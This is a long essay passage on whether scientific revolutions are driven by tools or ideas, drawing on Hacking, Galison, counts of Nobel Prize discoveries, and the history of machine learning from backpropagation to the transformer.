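Neher and Sakmann's long struggle with a glass seal is the kind of episode that philosophers of science used to overlook. In *Philosophy in the Laboratory*, Peter Galison noted that Ian Hacking and Patrick Heelan, from different philosophical traditions, both deplored their field's impoverished picture of experiment. Hacking tried to correct it by arguing about what experimenters can know, and Galison by writing long histories of physics laboratories. Neither held that tools come first, though readers often put both men on the side of tools, as Dyson did with Galison.

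### Experiments without a theory to test

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking argued against the view that an experiment is worth doing only if it tests a theory. His slogan was that experiment has a life of its own. The nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig had compared an experiment without an idea behind it to a child's rattle, which makes a noise but no music. Hacking accepted a weak reading of this claim, that experimenters need some notion of what they are doing and how their apparatus works. But he thought history was full of counterexamples to the strong reading, that they must be testing a theory about the thing they are studying.

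William Herschel's discovery of infrared radiation is one example. In 1800 Herschel was observing the sun through coloured filters and noticed that some let through a lot of heat but little light, while others did the opposite. No theory had led him to expect this. He spread sunlight into a spectrum with a prism and moved thermometers through the colours. The readings rose toward the red and were higher still just beyond it, where he could see nothing. Herschel first guessed that heat and light were the same kind of ray and that the eye responds to only some of them. He decided they were different after testing how well various materials transmit each. Later physicists returned to his first guess, but his observation of heat beyond the red held under either view.

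Hacking thought either theory or experiment could come first. Along with experiments that preceded theory, he described research prompted entirely by theory and cases in which theory and experiment happened to match. In one such case, in the mid-1960s, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson could not get rid of a faint, steady noise in their radio antenna, equivalent to a temperature about three degrees above absolute zero. Theorists at nearby Princeton were independently working out that a hot early universe should have left radiation of that sort.

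The microscope raises a harder question, since nobody can check its image of a cell with the naked eye. Biologists had relied on microscopes for about two centuries before Ernst Abbe explained, in 1873, how diffraction helps form the image. Hacking asked what had entitled them to believe what they saw. Part of his answer is that they also manipulated the cells they were looking at. They pushed a fine needle through a cell wall, injected fluid and watched it go in.

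Agreement between different instruments is another part of the answer. Under a low-powered electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dark dots, which might be real structures or might be produced by the electron beam. To check, biologists stained the platelets with a fluorescent dye and saw dots in the same arrangement under a light microscope. The two instruments depend on unrelated physical processes, so it would be an absurd coincidence if both kept producing the same false pattern.

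Hacking also based an argument on the tiny metal grids that biologists mount samples on so they can find the same cell again. A technician draws a large grid with a letter in each square, shrinks it photographically until it is too small to see, and deposits metal along the lines. The lettered grid is visible again through a microscope. The makers know the pattern because they made it, so they have good reason to trust the microscope's image of it.

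The standard objection to this is that observation is *theory-laden*, meaning that what scientists see, or how they describe it, depends on what they believe. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend took the most extreme position. Galison's *Trading Zone* quotes him as holding that observations are "fully theoretical", so a new theory could restructure every part of them. For the microscope, the objection is that lenses depend on optics and stains on chemistry, so the image cannot be independent evidence.

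Hacking accepted that many observations depend on theory, but he argued that this need not be the theory being tested. A biologist can rely on the optics of a lens to test a claim about cells without arguing in a circle, because the optics is not a theory about cells. He also pointed out that people can learn to observe without learning the theory. A young laboratory technician with little formal education may be the quickest to spot an oddity on a photographic plate.

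This reply works well for the platelets, but it fails for Priestley and Lavoisier's test of the "goodness" of air, which relied on a belief about the gases themselves. It also does not explain why anyone thought the dots in platelets were worth investigating. Hacking established that observation can be independent of the theory in question, which is enough to refute Feyerabend but still leaves ideas a large role.

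In *Experimentation and scientific realism*, an essay from the early 1980s, Hacking (1997) also argued that experimental physics provides the strongest evidence that things too small to observe are real, because physicists regularly use such things to investigate something else. For example, experimenters looking for fractions of an electron's charge on a small metal ball adjusted the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or positrons. By then, they were treating the electron as a tool rather than a hypothesis.

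### Adjusting theories and apparatus to each other

If experiments are partly independent of theory, why do the two agree so well in mature sciences? Hacking offered an explanation in a 1992 essay, *The Self-Vindication of the Laboratory Sciences*. He started from the physicist Pierre Duhem's earlier point that when a prediction fails, a physicist may be able to restore agreement without changing the main theory, by changing one of the other assumptions behind the prediction.

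Hacking extended this from assumptions to equipment and data. He listed fifteen elements of an experiment in three groups. *Ideas* include the question, the general theory and the account of how the apparatus works. *Things* include the sample, the detector and the other tools. *Marks* are the data and everything researchers do to them, from estimating errors to interpreting the results. A physicist who expects a signal and does not find it can revise the theory, rebuild the detector, correct the account of the detector, or find a better way to separate the signal from the background. Work continues until all of these agree.

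After decades of such adjustment, the theory fits the effects that the apparatus produces and the analysis picks out, and laboratories keep the kinds of apparatus that produce those effects reliably. Hacking called the result self-vindicating. He limited the claim to sciences that create or purify their phenomena in a laboratory, which excludes such fields as the study of fossils.

This gave Hacking an alternative to Kuhn's account of incommensurability, which stressed changes in the meaning of words. Hacking stressed that a new theory often has to fit measurements from new kinds of instrument, and nobody had ever fitted the old theory to those measurements. The old theory can remain accurate for measurements from the older instruments, which is why engineers still use Newton's mechanics.

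Hacking argued that even scientists who can adjust everything can't make every theory succeed, because the material world resists and most attempts to bring all the elements into line fail. That seems right, but his argument explains why a laboratory science is stable much better than it explains why one changes. Either a new instrument or a new idea can disturb the fit between the elements, and his account gives no reason to think one is more likely to do so than the other.

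### Hacking-type revolutions

Hacking's work on the history of probability supplied a different sense of revolution, which the historian of physics Silvan Schweber turned into a set of criteria in *On Kuhnian and Hacking-Type Revolutions* (2016). According to Schweber, a Hacking-type revolution above all introduces a new *style of reasoning*. It also transforms practice in many disciplines, combines pure with applied concerns, and creates new institutions or restructures old ones. It usually takes a long time, comes with substantial social change, and leaves the world with "a different feel".

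Kowalenko (2018), in *Scientific Styles, Plain Truth, and Truthfulness*, notes that Hacking loosely defined a scientific style as a way of finding things out about the world. A style authenticates itself because it sets the standards for what counts as true or false in its domain, rather than being justified by reaching truths that people could already recognise. Hacking's examples, borrowed from the historian Alistair Crombie, include mathematical proof from postulates, classification by comparison, laboratory experiment, and the statistical analysis of populations.

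The statistical style is the clearest case. During the nineteenth century, governments set up offices to collect figures on births, crimes and suicides. People began to make claims about a population's rates and averages, which nobody could have confirmed or refuted without such figures. Physicists later reasoned about the molecules of a gas in a similar way. Statisticians did not have to overthrow an earlier theory of suicide rates, because there hadn't been one. Schweber calls this *emplacement* rather than replacement, meaning that a science changes from within as scientists change the questions they ask and the answers they accept.

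Schweber applied the criteria to quantum physics between 1900 and 1980. In his account, the new style divides the microscopic world into levels, each with its own theory. A physicist who calculates the properties of an atom takes the mass and spin of its nucleus from measurement and leaves the explanation of those values to nuclear theory. Discoveries at a lower level rarely upset the theory above. Schweber thinks this view of the quantum revolution reveals more continuity with earlier knowledge.

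Quantum mechanics is also on Dyson's list of concept-driven revolutions, and it replaced classical ideas about particles that physicists had held for two centuries. The same episode can therefore be a replacement in the theory of the electron and an addition in the organisation of physics. Schweber's criteria do not settle whether tools or ideas were responsible either. The probabilistic revolution, for example, needed printed tables and census offices as well as the mathematics of chance.

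### Image and logic

Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) is a history of the instruments of particle physics, and its title names two traditions. Physicists in the *image* tradition made pictures. In a cloud chamber, a charged particle crossing a moist gas knocks electrons off molecules, droplets form along its path, and a camera records the track. A single clear photograph could persuade people that a new particle existed, as Carl Anderson's picture of a positron did in 1932.

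Physicists in the *logic* tradition counted many events and trusted the statistics more than any single event. A Geiger counter produces an electrical pulse when a particle passes through but gives no picture of it. By connecting several counters to a circuit that responded only when all of them fired together, physicists could select particles on a certain path. Each tradition had reason to distrust the other, since a single photograph may show a fluke and counters can miss events that physicists didn't think to select. The two traditions competed for decades, then merged in electronic detectors that use computers to build pictures from pulses. Computer programs written to analyse tracks in photographs helped bring the traditions together.

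Physicists' theories of matter changed repeatedly while people in both traditions kept building on their own earlier equipment. Galison drew a general model from this. The logical positivists, a group of philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, had thought that observations accumulate steadily while theories are replaced. Kuhn's generation put theory first and held that when theory changes abruptly, observation changes with it. In *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, Galison objected that both views privilege one activity and so allow too few patterns of change.

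In Galison's own model, theory, experiment and instruments each have breaks, usually at different times. He compared this to a brick wall, in which the joints of one row do not line up with those of the next. When quantum mechanics transformed theory in 1926 and 1927, experimenters went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before. Galison expected staggered breaks because experimenters will want to test a radical new theory with the instruments they trust most, so they avoid changing both at once.

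Galison differed from Hacking over theory. Hacking doubted entities that only theory requires, such as black holes, because nobody can manipulate them. Galison replied that constraints limit what theorists can invent. Changing a sign in an equation may violate a symmetry, and leaving out a particle may produce probabilities that make no sense. Black holes follow from so many different assumptions about matter that they are almost impossible to avoid. Galison likened these constraints to an experimental effect that persists however the experimenter varies the apparatus. He wanted "a rough parity" between theory, experiment and instruments.

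Galison's model is easier to illustrate than to refute, because he allowed that breaks sometimes coincide and that instrument makers and experimenters have not always been separate groups. A historian who found a counterexample could treat it as an exception. The model is most useful as a warning against assuming that a field changes all at once.

### Trading zones

Galison's view that theory and experiment change at different times raised a problem. If theorists and experimenters have separate journals, separate meetings and different beliefs about what exists, they are what Kuhn would call incommensurable communities. An unbroken tradition of experiment could hardly give physics continuity through a change of theory if the two groups could not understand each other.

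Galison tested this on mass, Kuhn's favourite example. Around 1905 four theorists disagreed about the electron. Max Abraham took it to be a rigid charged sphere. Hendrik Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved through the ether, and Henri Poincaré added a force to stop Lorentz's electron from blowing apart. Einstein started from clocks and rulers and made no claim about the electron's structure. Walter Kaufmann, and later Alfred Bucherer, bent the paths of fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields to measure how their mass changes with speed.

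All four theorists accepted that such measurements were relevant to their theories. When Kaufmann's results contradicted his theory, Lorentz wrote that he was "at the end of my Latin". Einstein suspected an error in the experiment, but he calculated predictions for it and designed his own version. The theorists meant different things by "mass" but agreed on what to measure. Kuhn could fairly answer that Einstein kept his theory despite the data, so the experiment did not settle the dispute by itself.

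To explain how such cooperation works, Galison borrowed from anthropology. In the Cauca valley in Colombia, some peasants secretly had a banknote baptised in place of a child, believing that the note would later return to its owner and bring others with it. The landowners they dealt with saw money as capital, but both sides could still agree on the price of eggs. Galison calls a setting like this a *trading zone*, where groups coordinate locally although they disagree about what the exchanged things mean. Trading peoples often develop a *pidgin*, a simplified contact language, which can expand into a full language, a *creole*, if children grow up speaking it. He thinks scientists do something similar with simplified theories, standard circuits and computer programs.

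Galison's most convincing example comes from wartime radar. Microwaves are about as long as ordinary electrical components, so the usual circuit theory fails for them, and solving the full equations of electromagnetism for every bend and junction in a metal pipe was impractical. The theorist Julian Schwinger, working with engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adopted their trick of replacing a complicated region of the pipe with a simple imaginary circuit that had the same effect on anything measured from outside.

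After the war Schwinger worked on the quantum theory of light and electrons, where the details of very high-energy processes were just as intractable. In 1947 he gathered them into a few adjustable quantities and calculated only what experimenters could observe, a method physicists call *renormalisation*. He later wrote that the radar work had led him to this approach. Schwinger thus took a way of thinking, rather than a device, from people who were building equipment and applied it to fundamental physics.

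### Monte Carlo

The trading zone Galison studied most closely formed around the first electronic computers. *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone* begins with the designers of nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. They needed to track neutrons through a mass of uranium or plutonium, where each neutron may bounce off a nucleus, be absorbed by it, or split it and release more neutrons. The equations were unsolvable, and experiments for the hydrogen bomb were also impossible because its fuel had to reach about a hundred million degrees.

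Stanislaw Ulam and Nicholas Metropolis explained the way out in 1949 with the game of solitaire. Calculating the chance that a game will come out is impractical, but anyone can play many games and count the successes. The *Monte Carlo* method, which Metropolis named after the casino, does this with particles. In John von Neumann's plan for neutrons, the chance that a neutron travels a distance *d* without hitting anything is 10^(−*fd*), where *f* depends on the material. The computer picks a random number λ between 0 and 1, sets it equal to that chance, and solves for the distance:

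d = −log₁₀(λ) / f

If *f* is 0.1 per centimetre, the neutron travels about 3 centimetres before it collides when the draw is 0.5, and 20 centimetres when the draw is 0.01. Further draws determine what happens at the collision. After simulating many neutrons, the computer has a sample of what the bomb would do.

A computer that follows fixed rules cannot produce truly random numbers, and von Neumann joked that anyone who made random digits by arithmetic was in "a state of sin". He instead squared an eight-digit number, kept the middle eight digits, and repeated the process on the result. The sequence must eventually cycle, but he needed only a few thousand numbers that looked random.

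Computing power was scarce. Von Neumann estimated in 1949 that one simulation of the proposed hydrogen bomb would take a person working by hand 211 years. The ENIAC, the leading electronic computer of the mid-1940s, was fast enough for the simpler parts but could store only twenty numbers. Statisticians pointed out that they had long used sampling, which suggests that the idea was old and only the machine was new. Ulam disagreed, arguing that earlier mathematicians had turned problems about chance into equations, while he and von Neumann used chance to solve equations.

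The computer also changed the theory. To calculate how a shock wave moves through a gas, von Neumann replaced the continuous gas of the textbooks with a row of beads on springs, because a computer could handle beads. He defended the change as realistic only afterward, arguing that a gas really does consist of separate molecules. He hoped that about a hundred beads could stand in for some 10²³ molecules.

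People who used the method disagreed about what it was. The chemist Gilbert King held that nature is fundamentally random, and that a simulation therefore copies it more directly than any equation can. The mathematicians John Hammersley and Keith Morton called the random element "a nuisance and a necessary evil". Many physicists described their runs as experiments because, like experimenters, they spent their days tracking errors and reducing statistical uncertainty. These groups could still work together because they all learned the same techniques for generating random numbers and judging results. In Galison's words, "Practice proceeded while interpretation collapsed." By the 1960s this pidgin had become a creole, with its own journals and specialists.

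Schweber and Matthias Wächter argued in 2000 that computer modelling and simulation amount to a Hacking-type revolution. Monte Carlo fits most of the criteria. The method spread from weapons to chemistry, weather and cosmic rays, new institutions supported it, and physicists kept using differential equations. It is less clear that it introduced a new style of reasoning. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, argue that a simulation only draws conclusions from the assumptions built into it, by the same kind of inference as any other argument. If so, the computer greatly expanded what scientists can do by making an old style of reasoning more powerful, but it did not meet Hacking's central criterion of creating a new one.

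### The dispute over Einstein's clocks

In *Einstein's Clocks, Poincaré's Maps* (2003), Galison examined special relativity, a revolution that almost everyone credits to an idea. The theory depends on what it means for distant events to happen at the same time. Einstein proposed to settle this by exchanging light signals between clocks and allowing for their travel time. Suppose that lamps at the two ends of a moving train flash together, according to people on the platform. A conductor in the middle of the train is moving toward the light from the front, so it reaches him first. He is halfway between the lamps, and light travels at the same speed for him as for everyone else, so he must conclude that the front lamp flashed first. Whether two distant events are simultaneous therefore depends on the observer's motion.

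Galison and Burnett (2003), in *Einstein, Poincaré & Modernity*, discuss how Galison came to doubt historians' usual view that Einstein's clocks and trains were just props for a thought experiment. Standing in a railway station, Galison noticed that the second hands of all the platform clocks moved together, and wondered whether Einstein had noticed such clocks too. He found that Switzerland had been a centre of the clock industry and that patents for clocks linked by electrical signals had passed through the Bern patent office, where Einstein worked from 1902.

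Poincaré's connection was even closer. From the early 1890s he worked with the French Bureau of Longitude, whose surveyors compared distant clocks by telegraph to make maps. Their records have a column for the signal's travel time. In 1898 Poincaré argued in a philosophy journal that simultaneity is a convention, using telegraphic longitude as an illustration. In 1900 he applied the procedure to Lorentz's physics. Galison denies that clocks caused either man's theory. He compares the period to a fluid at its critical point, where liquid and vapour keep turning into each other at every scale, and says that technology, philosophy and physics interacted in the same way, with none driving the others.

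Martínez (2004), in *Material History and Imaginary Clocks*, admired Galison's research but found the evidence about Einstein thin. Galison writes four times that in May 1905 Einstein explained his breakthrough to his friend Michele Besso by pointing to one clock tower in Bern and another in the village of Muri. Martínez traced the story back through a biography to a recollection by a different colleague, Josef Sauter, who was 84 at the time. Sauter said only that Einstein had asked him to imagine a clock on a tower in each place, and did not mention Besso or any pointing.

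Martínez's other main objection is that synchronising clocks is not the same as defining simultaneity. Nineteenth-century engineers who coordinated clocks generally assumed that there was a true answer about which events were simultaneous, and they tried to approximate it. Einstein's new step was to deny that there is a single answer for observers in relative motion, and no network of stationary clocks suggests that. Einstein also credited the philosophers David Hume and Ernst Mach as influences, but never credited timekeeping technology.

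Some evidence that Galison did not use supports his side. Einstein's first biographer reported in 1921 that Einstein saw a definite connection between what he learned at the patent office and his theoretical work of the same years. Besso, the only person Einstein thanked in the 1905 paper, was an engineer in the same office. Still, this is much weaker than the evidence for Schwinger, who named the particular habit of thought he had carried over from radar.

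Martínez found the case for Poincaré strong, but thought it suggested a sequence more than a convergence. Poincaré joined the Bureau first, published the philosophical argument next, and changed the physics last. Einstein probably knew some of Poincaré's work, so clock technology may have influenced relativity through Poincaré's writings, even if the patents on Einstein's desk did not inspire him. If so, a tool helped supply one component of the theory, but the relativity of simultaneity was itself an idea.

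Histories this detailed are the best evidence of what came first and how one thing led to another. They can show that Poincaré worked with telegraph surveyors before he wrote about simultaneity, or how an engineer's shortcut became a method in quantum theory, but not how often such things happen. Hacking needed an observation that came before its theory, so he chose Herschel, and Galison chose places where machines and theories met. A hundred more cases selected this way would still not show whether most revolutions begin with a tool, because nobody has counted the ones historians left out.

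## Counts of prize-winning discoveries

Lists of prizes are one way to avoid hand-picked cases, because a committee chose the discoveries without asking whether tools or ideas had produced them. *There Is Nothing So Theoretical as a Good Method*, by the psychologist Anthony Greenwald (2012), sorted two decades of Nobel Prizes into contributions to method and contributions to theory. *Redefining the scientific method*, by Alexander Krauss (2024), used a much larger sample of more than 750 discoveries. Both worked from lists that anyone can check, whereas Dyson never published his list of tool-driven revolutions. Greenwald and Krauss both concluded that methods deserve far more credit than they get, but Greenwald classed 82% of the prizes he studied as awards for method, while Krauss counts only 28% of all Nobel-winning discoveries as new methods or tools.

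### Greenwald's coding

Greenwald began by listing thirteen theoretical disputes in his own field, cognitive and social psychology, that researchers had tried to settle with experiments meant to be decisive. The disputes were 44 years old on average, and he thought only one had been resolved. That dispute, which dated from the early 1970s, was about whether people who compare two tilted shapes rotate a picture in their minds or reason with something more like sentences. Around 2000, studies using brain scans and magnetic stimulation of the brain clearly supported the picture view.

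To see how other sciences advance, he classified every Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1991 to 2011 as an award for theory or for method. Some prizes honoured two separate contributions, so he counted 77 awards. He read the official one-sentence citation and the press release for each. The word "theory" in a citation almost always meant an award for theory, while "method", "invention" or "studies" usually meant an award for method. "Discovery" could mean either, but he placed most discoveries under method, reasoning that a method had made a new observation possible. He classified all the awards by himself and counted two of them as half theory and half method.

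| Field | Method | Theory | Method awards that used an existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Chemistry | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| Medicine | 21 | 2 | 11⅓ |
| Total | 63 | 14 | 18⅓ |

In the last column, Greenwald counted a method as existing unless the press release said that the winners had created it. (The column includes a third of an award because one of three people who shared a prize had used existing methods.) In medicine, more than half of the method awards went to people using techniques that were already available. Across the three fields, about 45 of the 77 awards, or 58%, were for work based on a new method, a much smaller majority than 82%.

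Greenwald saw methods and theories as complementary. Existing theory had often guided the design of a prize-winning method, as when physicists built detectors for particles that theorists had predicted. New methods had also produced data that led to theories nobody could have thought of before.

Greenwald's "method" category includes many awards that most people would classify differently. In his published coding sheet, more than half of the method awards were cited for a discovery. Some of these discoveries were tools, such as magnetic resonance imaging. Others were facts about the world, such as the accelerating expansion of the universe, which astronomers found with established techniques. Stanley Prusiner won for showing that a protein can be infectious, which the citation describes as "a new biological principle of infection". Greenwald classed this as method, though he noted that Prusiner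 had used existing techniques. If he used them to find a new principle, the award belongs with ideas.

The two chemistry awards of 1998 show how fine the distinction between theory and method can be. Walter Kohn won for a theory that simplifies the mathematics of chemical bonding, and John Pople for computational methods that apply quantum mechanics to molecules. Greenwald counted Kohn's award as theory and Pople's as method, in line with the prize citations, although both men had contributed mathematics that helps chemists calculate the properties of molecules. He counted the whole physics award that year as method, although one of its three winners, Robert Laughlin, was a theorist who had explained what the other two found in their experiment.

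### Krauss's larger sample

Krauss's sample of 761 discoveries includes all 533 that won a Nobel Prize (including economics) between 1901 and 2022. The other 228 come from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries, so the sample also covers work from before the prizes existed. For each discovery, he used the publication that announced it to record how the researchers had worked.

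Krauss first challenged the textbook scientific method, in which researchers observe, form a hypothesis and test it by experiment. A quarter of the discoveries involved no experiment, 19% tested no hypothesis, and 6% used no observation. Among discoveries since 1900, 23% involved no experiment and 17% tested no hypothesis. Some of the coding is debatable. Krauss says that nobody carried out an experiment to discover the double helix, because the discovery relied on Franklin's images. But to make those images, Franklin had to prepare DNA fibres, control their humidity and fire X-rays at them, which many scientists would call an experiment.

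Krauss found that the only thing all modern discoveries had in common was the use of a "sophisticated" method or instrument, which he defines as one that extends our senses or our ability to reason. The category includes mathematics and statistics as well as lasers and centrifuges. Statistical methods appear in 62% of all the discoveries.

Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, asked the narrower question of how scientists come to invent important tools. He counted 149 of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries, or 28%, as methods or tools in themselves. The other 384 were experimental or theoretical breakthroughs. Greenwald's 82% is higher partly because the two counts cover different years and fields, but mostly because Greenwald classed experimental findings under method, while Krauss grouped them with theoretical breakthroughs.

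Krauss then looked closely at ten tools that had contributed most often to later prizes, including the electron microscope, X-ray diffraction and the polymerase chain reaction, which copies small samples of DNA. Most of the inventors had run into a practical limit of an older tool, and few were famous. The inventors were 34 on average, compared with 39 for other prizewinners. Most of the tools cost very little to develop. For example, Ernest Lawrence spent about $25 on his first working particle accelerator in 1929.

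Krauss also published a general statistical analysis in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* in 2026. According to a summary by the website AcademicJobs, 25% of the Nobel-winning discoveries came from people who had built the tool they needed, 47% came from people who adopted someone else's, and the remaining 28% were themselves tools. By the same account, the average time from a tool to the discovery it led to was 30 years in the nineteenth century and has fallen sharply since. Krauss concludes that new methods and tools trigger discoveries, and that the pace of toolmaking is the best available predictor of future discoveries.

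### What counts as a method

The finding that every modern discovery used a sophisticated method is nearly true by definition, because mathematics counts as a method. Krauss classes Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes as a discovery made with "only a method or instrument", though it involved no observation or experiment. It is hard to imagine a discovery in modern physics that would not qualify under a definition this broad.

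Many of these methods are also ideas. One of Krauss's ten great tools is modern statistics, which Ronald Fisher developed with little more than a calculator. Others, such as the centrifuge, are machines. A count that combines the two supports the uncontroversial claim that scientists depend on techniques, but not the claim that instruments matter more than concepts.

The problem is worst in economics. Krauss (2024), in *How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge and the field's influential empirical methods*, concludes that new methods are the main cause of advances in the field. His examples are econometrics, randomised trials and game theory, which he says was essential to the new field of information economics. Game theory is a mathematical account of how people behave when each person's result depends on what the others do, and most economists would call it a theory. Greenwald,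 who also favours methods, had left economics out of his study because he considered most of its prizes to be for theory.

Krauss's claim that *new* tools trigger discoveries is much better, because it could be false. Scientists might make most discoveries by thinking harder about old data or by using decades-old equipment. But testing the claim would require data on more than prize-winning discoveries.

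### The missing failures

Suppose a committee has honoured 100 discoveries, of which 80 came from projects that used a new tool and 20 from projects that pursued a new idea with old equipment. New tools look four times as productive on this list, but the list leaves out the projects that won nothing.

| Type of project | Projects started | Prize-winning discoveries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
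| New tool | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| New idea, old equipment | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

In this example, new tools account for 80% of the prizes, but a project with a new idea was twice as likely to succeed. The 80% is the probability that a discovery on the list used a new tool. Anyone deciding what to work on needs the probability that a project with a new tool will lead to a discovery, which is 1%, and the same probability for a new idea, which is 2%. With tools winning 80% of the prizes, new ideas have the higher success rate whenever new tools attract more than four times as many projects.

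Greenwald's count of 63 awards to 14 is a ratio of 4.5 to 1. If scientists doing experiments and developing techniques outnumbered theorists by more than that, theorists won more prizes per person. In medicine the ratio of awards was about 10 to 1, but medical research has so few full-time theorists that nearly all the prizes were bound to go to other people.

The Nobel committees also have their own preferences. Alfred Nobel's will asked for discoveries, inventions and improvements and did not mention theories. A theorist usually has to wait for experimenters to confirm the theory, and may die before that happens. Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa explained a broken symmetry in particle physics in the early 1970s and won in 2008, after experiments had confirmed their explanation. The seven books in Krauss's sample have different biases but, like the prizes, they list only successes.

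Krauss compares his toolmakers only with people who made other Nobel-winning discoveries. This comparison can show that the inventors of very successful tools were younger than other laureates, but it cannot show that a young outsider with a cheap device has a good chance of changing a science, because the data leave out people whose cheap devices led nowhere. This weakens the case for his main proposal, a network of "methods labs" devoted to inventing tools. Such labs may be a good idea, but their likely return depends on how often toolmaking fails.

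Leaving out failures also undermines an argument Krauss makes against Kuhn. *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* uses the same discoveries to argue that science is cumulative and does not advance by replacing one paradigm with another. But books of great discoveries have little reason to include discarded theories such as phlogiston or caloric. A sample chosen for lasting importance will make science look cumulative, however many such theories there were.

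### What the counts say about "driven"

The claim that tools are necessary holds up well for particular discoveries. Biologists could not see the structure of viruses before the electron microscope. Physicists could not detect gravitational waves until 2015, when they had an instrument that could measure a change in distance one ten-thousandth the width of a proton. But they built that instrument because Einstein's theory predicted the waves, so the idea was necessary too.

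The counts do not support a general rule about whether observation or theory comes first. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, applied a distinction of Kuhn's to the physics prizes from 1972 to 2024. Sometimes scientists observe something unexpected and then work out what it is, as with oxygen, and sometimes they predict something and then find it, as with the Higgs boson, a particle detected in 2012, almost 50 years after the prediction. Schindler found that the prize-winning discoveries fit this division. He also found support for Kuhn's view that a discovery requires at least a partly correct understanding of what was observed.

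Krauss's own figure of 28% is the best estimate of how often the prize-winning discovery was itself a new tool. The other 72% of prizes were for a new finding or theory, even if a tool had made it possible.

If researchers lack only a tool, discoveries should come soon after someone builds it, but if they lack an idea, the tool may exist for decades first. According to AcademicJobs, 51% of the prize-winning discoveries made since 1975 came within four years of the tool, which suggests that tools have often been what researchers lacked in recent decades. The short gap could be partly an artefact, however. Scientists now use many methods in each project, and new ones appear all the time, so the newest method behind any discovery is likely to be recent whether or not the discovery depended on it.

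Krauss extends this argument to lucky discoveries in *Predictable serendipity* (2026). Scientists reported a stroke of luck in about one in six major discoveries, and he argues that most of them were the first to use a powerful new tool and that others with the same tool could have found the same thing. One of his examples is the discovery of X-rays with a discharge tube, a glass vessel in which electricity passes through a thin gas. But physicists had been working with similar tubes for about two decades when Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing across his laboratory in 1895. Many of them could have made the discovery, as Krauss says, but probably few would have stopped to investigate the glow.

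## Histories of machine learning's major shifts

Machine learning is young enough that historians can date most of its ideas and tools to within a year or two. The record also includes failures, because researchers kept publishing on neural networks through decades when the networks did not work very well. Historians can therefore study the long waits before success, which a list of prizes leaves out.

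### Backpropagation in the 1980s

Most early AI researchers worked on *symbolic* systems, which store knowledge as explicit statements and reason from it with rules. These approaches dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s and did not draw on statistics, according to a history column in Communications of the ACM. Fewer researchers worked on neural networks. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the best known of these, the perceptron, in 1958. It had a single layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron cannot learn some very simple rules.

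One such rule is to turn on when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that a unit turns on whenever

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs (0 or 1) and w₁, w₂ and b are adjustable. The unit has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so b cannot be positive. It has to turn on for either input alone, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive, and so must their total, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. But if b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as that total, so the unit also turns on when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights works.

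A second layer solves the problem. One unit turns on if at least one input is 1, another turns on only if both are, and a third subtracts the second from the first. Training is the hard part, because the examples give the right values for the output but not for the *hidden* units in between. Backpropagation solves this by calculating how much each hidden weight contributed to the final error.

Historians usually date the revival to 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden units to do useful things. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates the algorithm's invention to 1963 and an independent reinvention to 1976. Researchers had lacked a way to train hidden units, or at least had not noticed that they already had one. This shift favours ideas over tools as the driver, because the small networks of the 1980s ran on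 ordinary computers and what changed was researchers' view of what a network could learn.

Neural network research also stalled. An ordinary processor carries out instructions more or less one after another and fetches data from memory through a single narrow channel, so it is poorly suited to the large multiplications in a neural network. AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which were designed for logic, and Hooker finds no convenient language for neural networks until Matlab's toolbox of the early 1990s. Engineers built parallel computers in the 1980s, but most of the ones that worked were also designed for logic programming. By the early 2000s, many researchers had moved to rival methods that were easier to train.

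### Image recognition in 2012

The network that won ImageNet was *convolutional*: it applied the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. A unit connected to every value in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image would need about 150,000 weights, whereas a filter covering an 11-by-11-pixel patch needs only 363 and can detect the same edge anywhere in the image. Kunihiko Fukushima described a network of this type in the early 1980s, and Yann LeCun trained one with backpropagation in 1989.

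The graphics chips and the ImageNet photographs came much later. Researchers began trying the chips on neural networks around 2004. Koch and Peterson, in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), date the breakthrough to 2007, when Andrew Ng and his students showed that the chips made training vastly faster. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another group did the same with two cores and four graphics chips. The ImageNet photographs appeared in 2009, and the contest began in 2010.

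These dates fit the view that researchers lacked the chips and data for about twenty years, and that for a short time afterwards few were willing to combine them with the old design. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, note that nobody entered a deep network in the first two contests, when the best error rate was 25.8%, and that only one team did in 2012, winning with 16.4%. The delay was not universal, since Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had won four smaller vision competitions with deep networks in the year and a half before that.

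Koch and Peterson regard the winning design as nearly identical to LeCun's, apart from its size and its ability to run on graphics chips. This understates the importance of some small ideas. Older networks passed each unit's total through an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, so over eight layers the curve alone can shrink the training signal by a factor of 4⁸, or about 65,000. The Toronto team replaced the curve with a function that outputs zero for negative totals and leaves positive ones unchanged, which takes one line of algebra that someone could have written in 1989. The new function's slope is 1 for any active unit, so it does not shrink the signal there. Dotan and Milli report that many researchers consider this change essential to the revival of deep learning.

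### The transformer and large language models

Before 2017 most networks for language were *recurrent*. They read one word at a time and kept a running summary h of the text so far:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current word and hₜ₋₁ is the summary after the previous word. Calculating the thousandth summary requires the 999th, so a chip with thousands of processors is idle most of the time.

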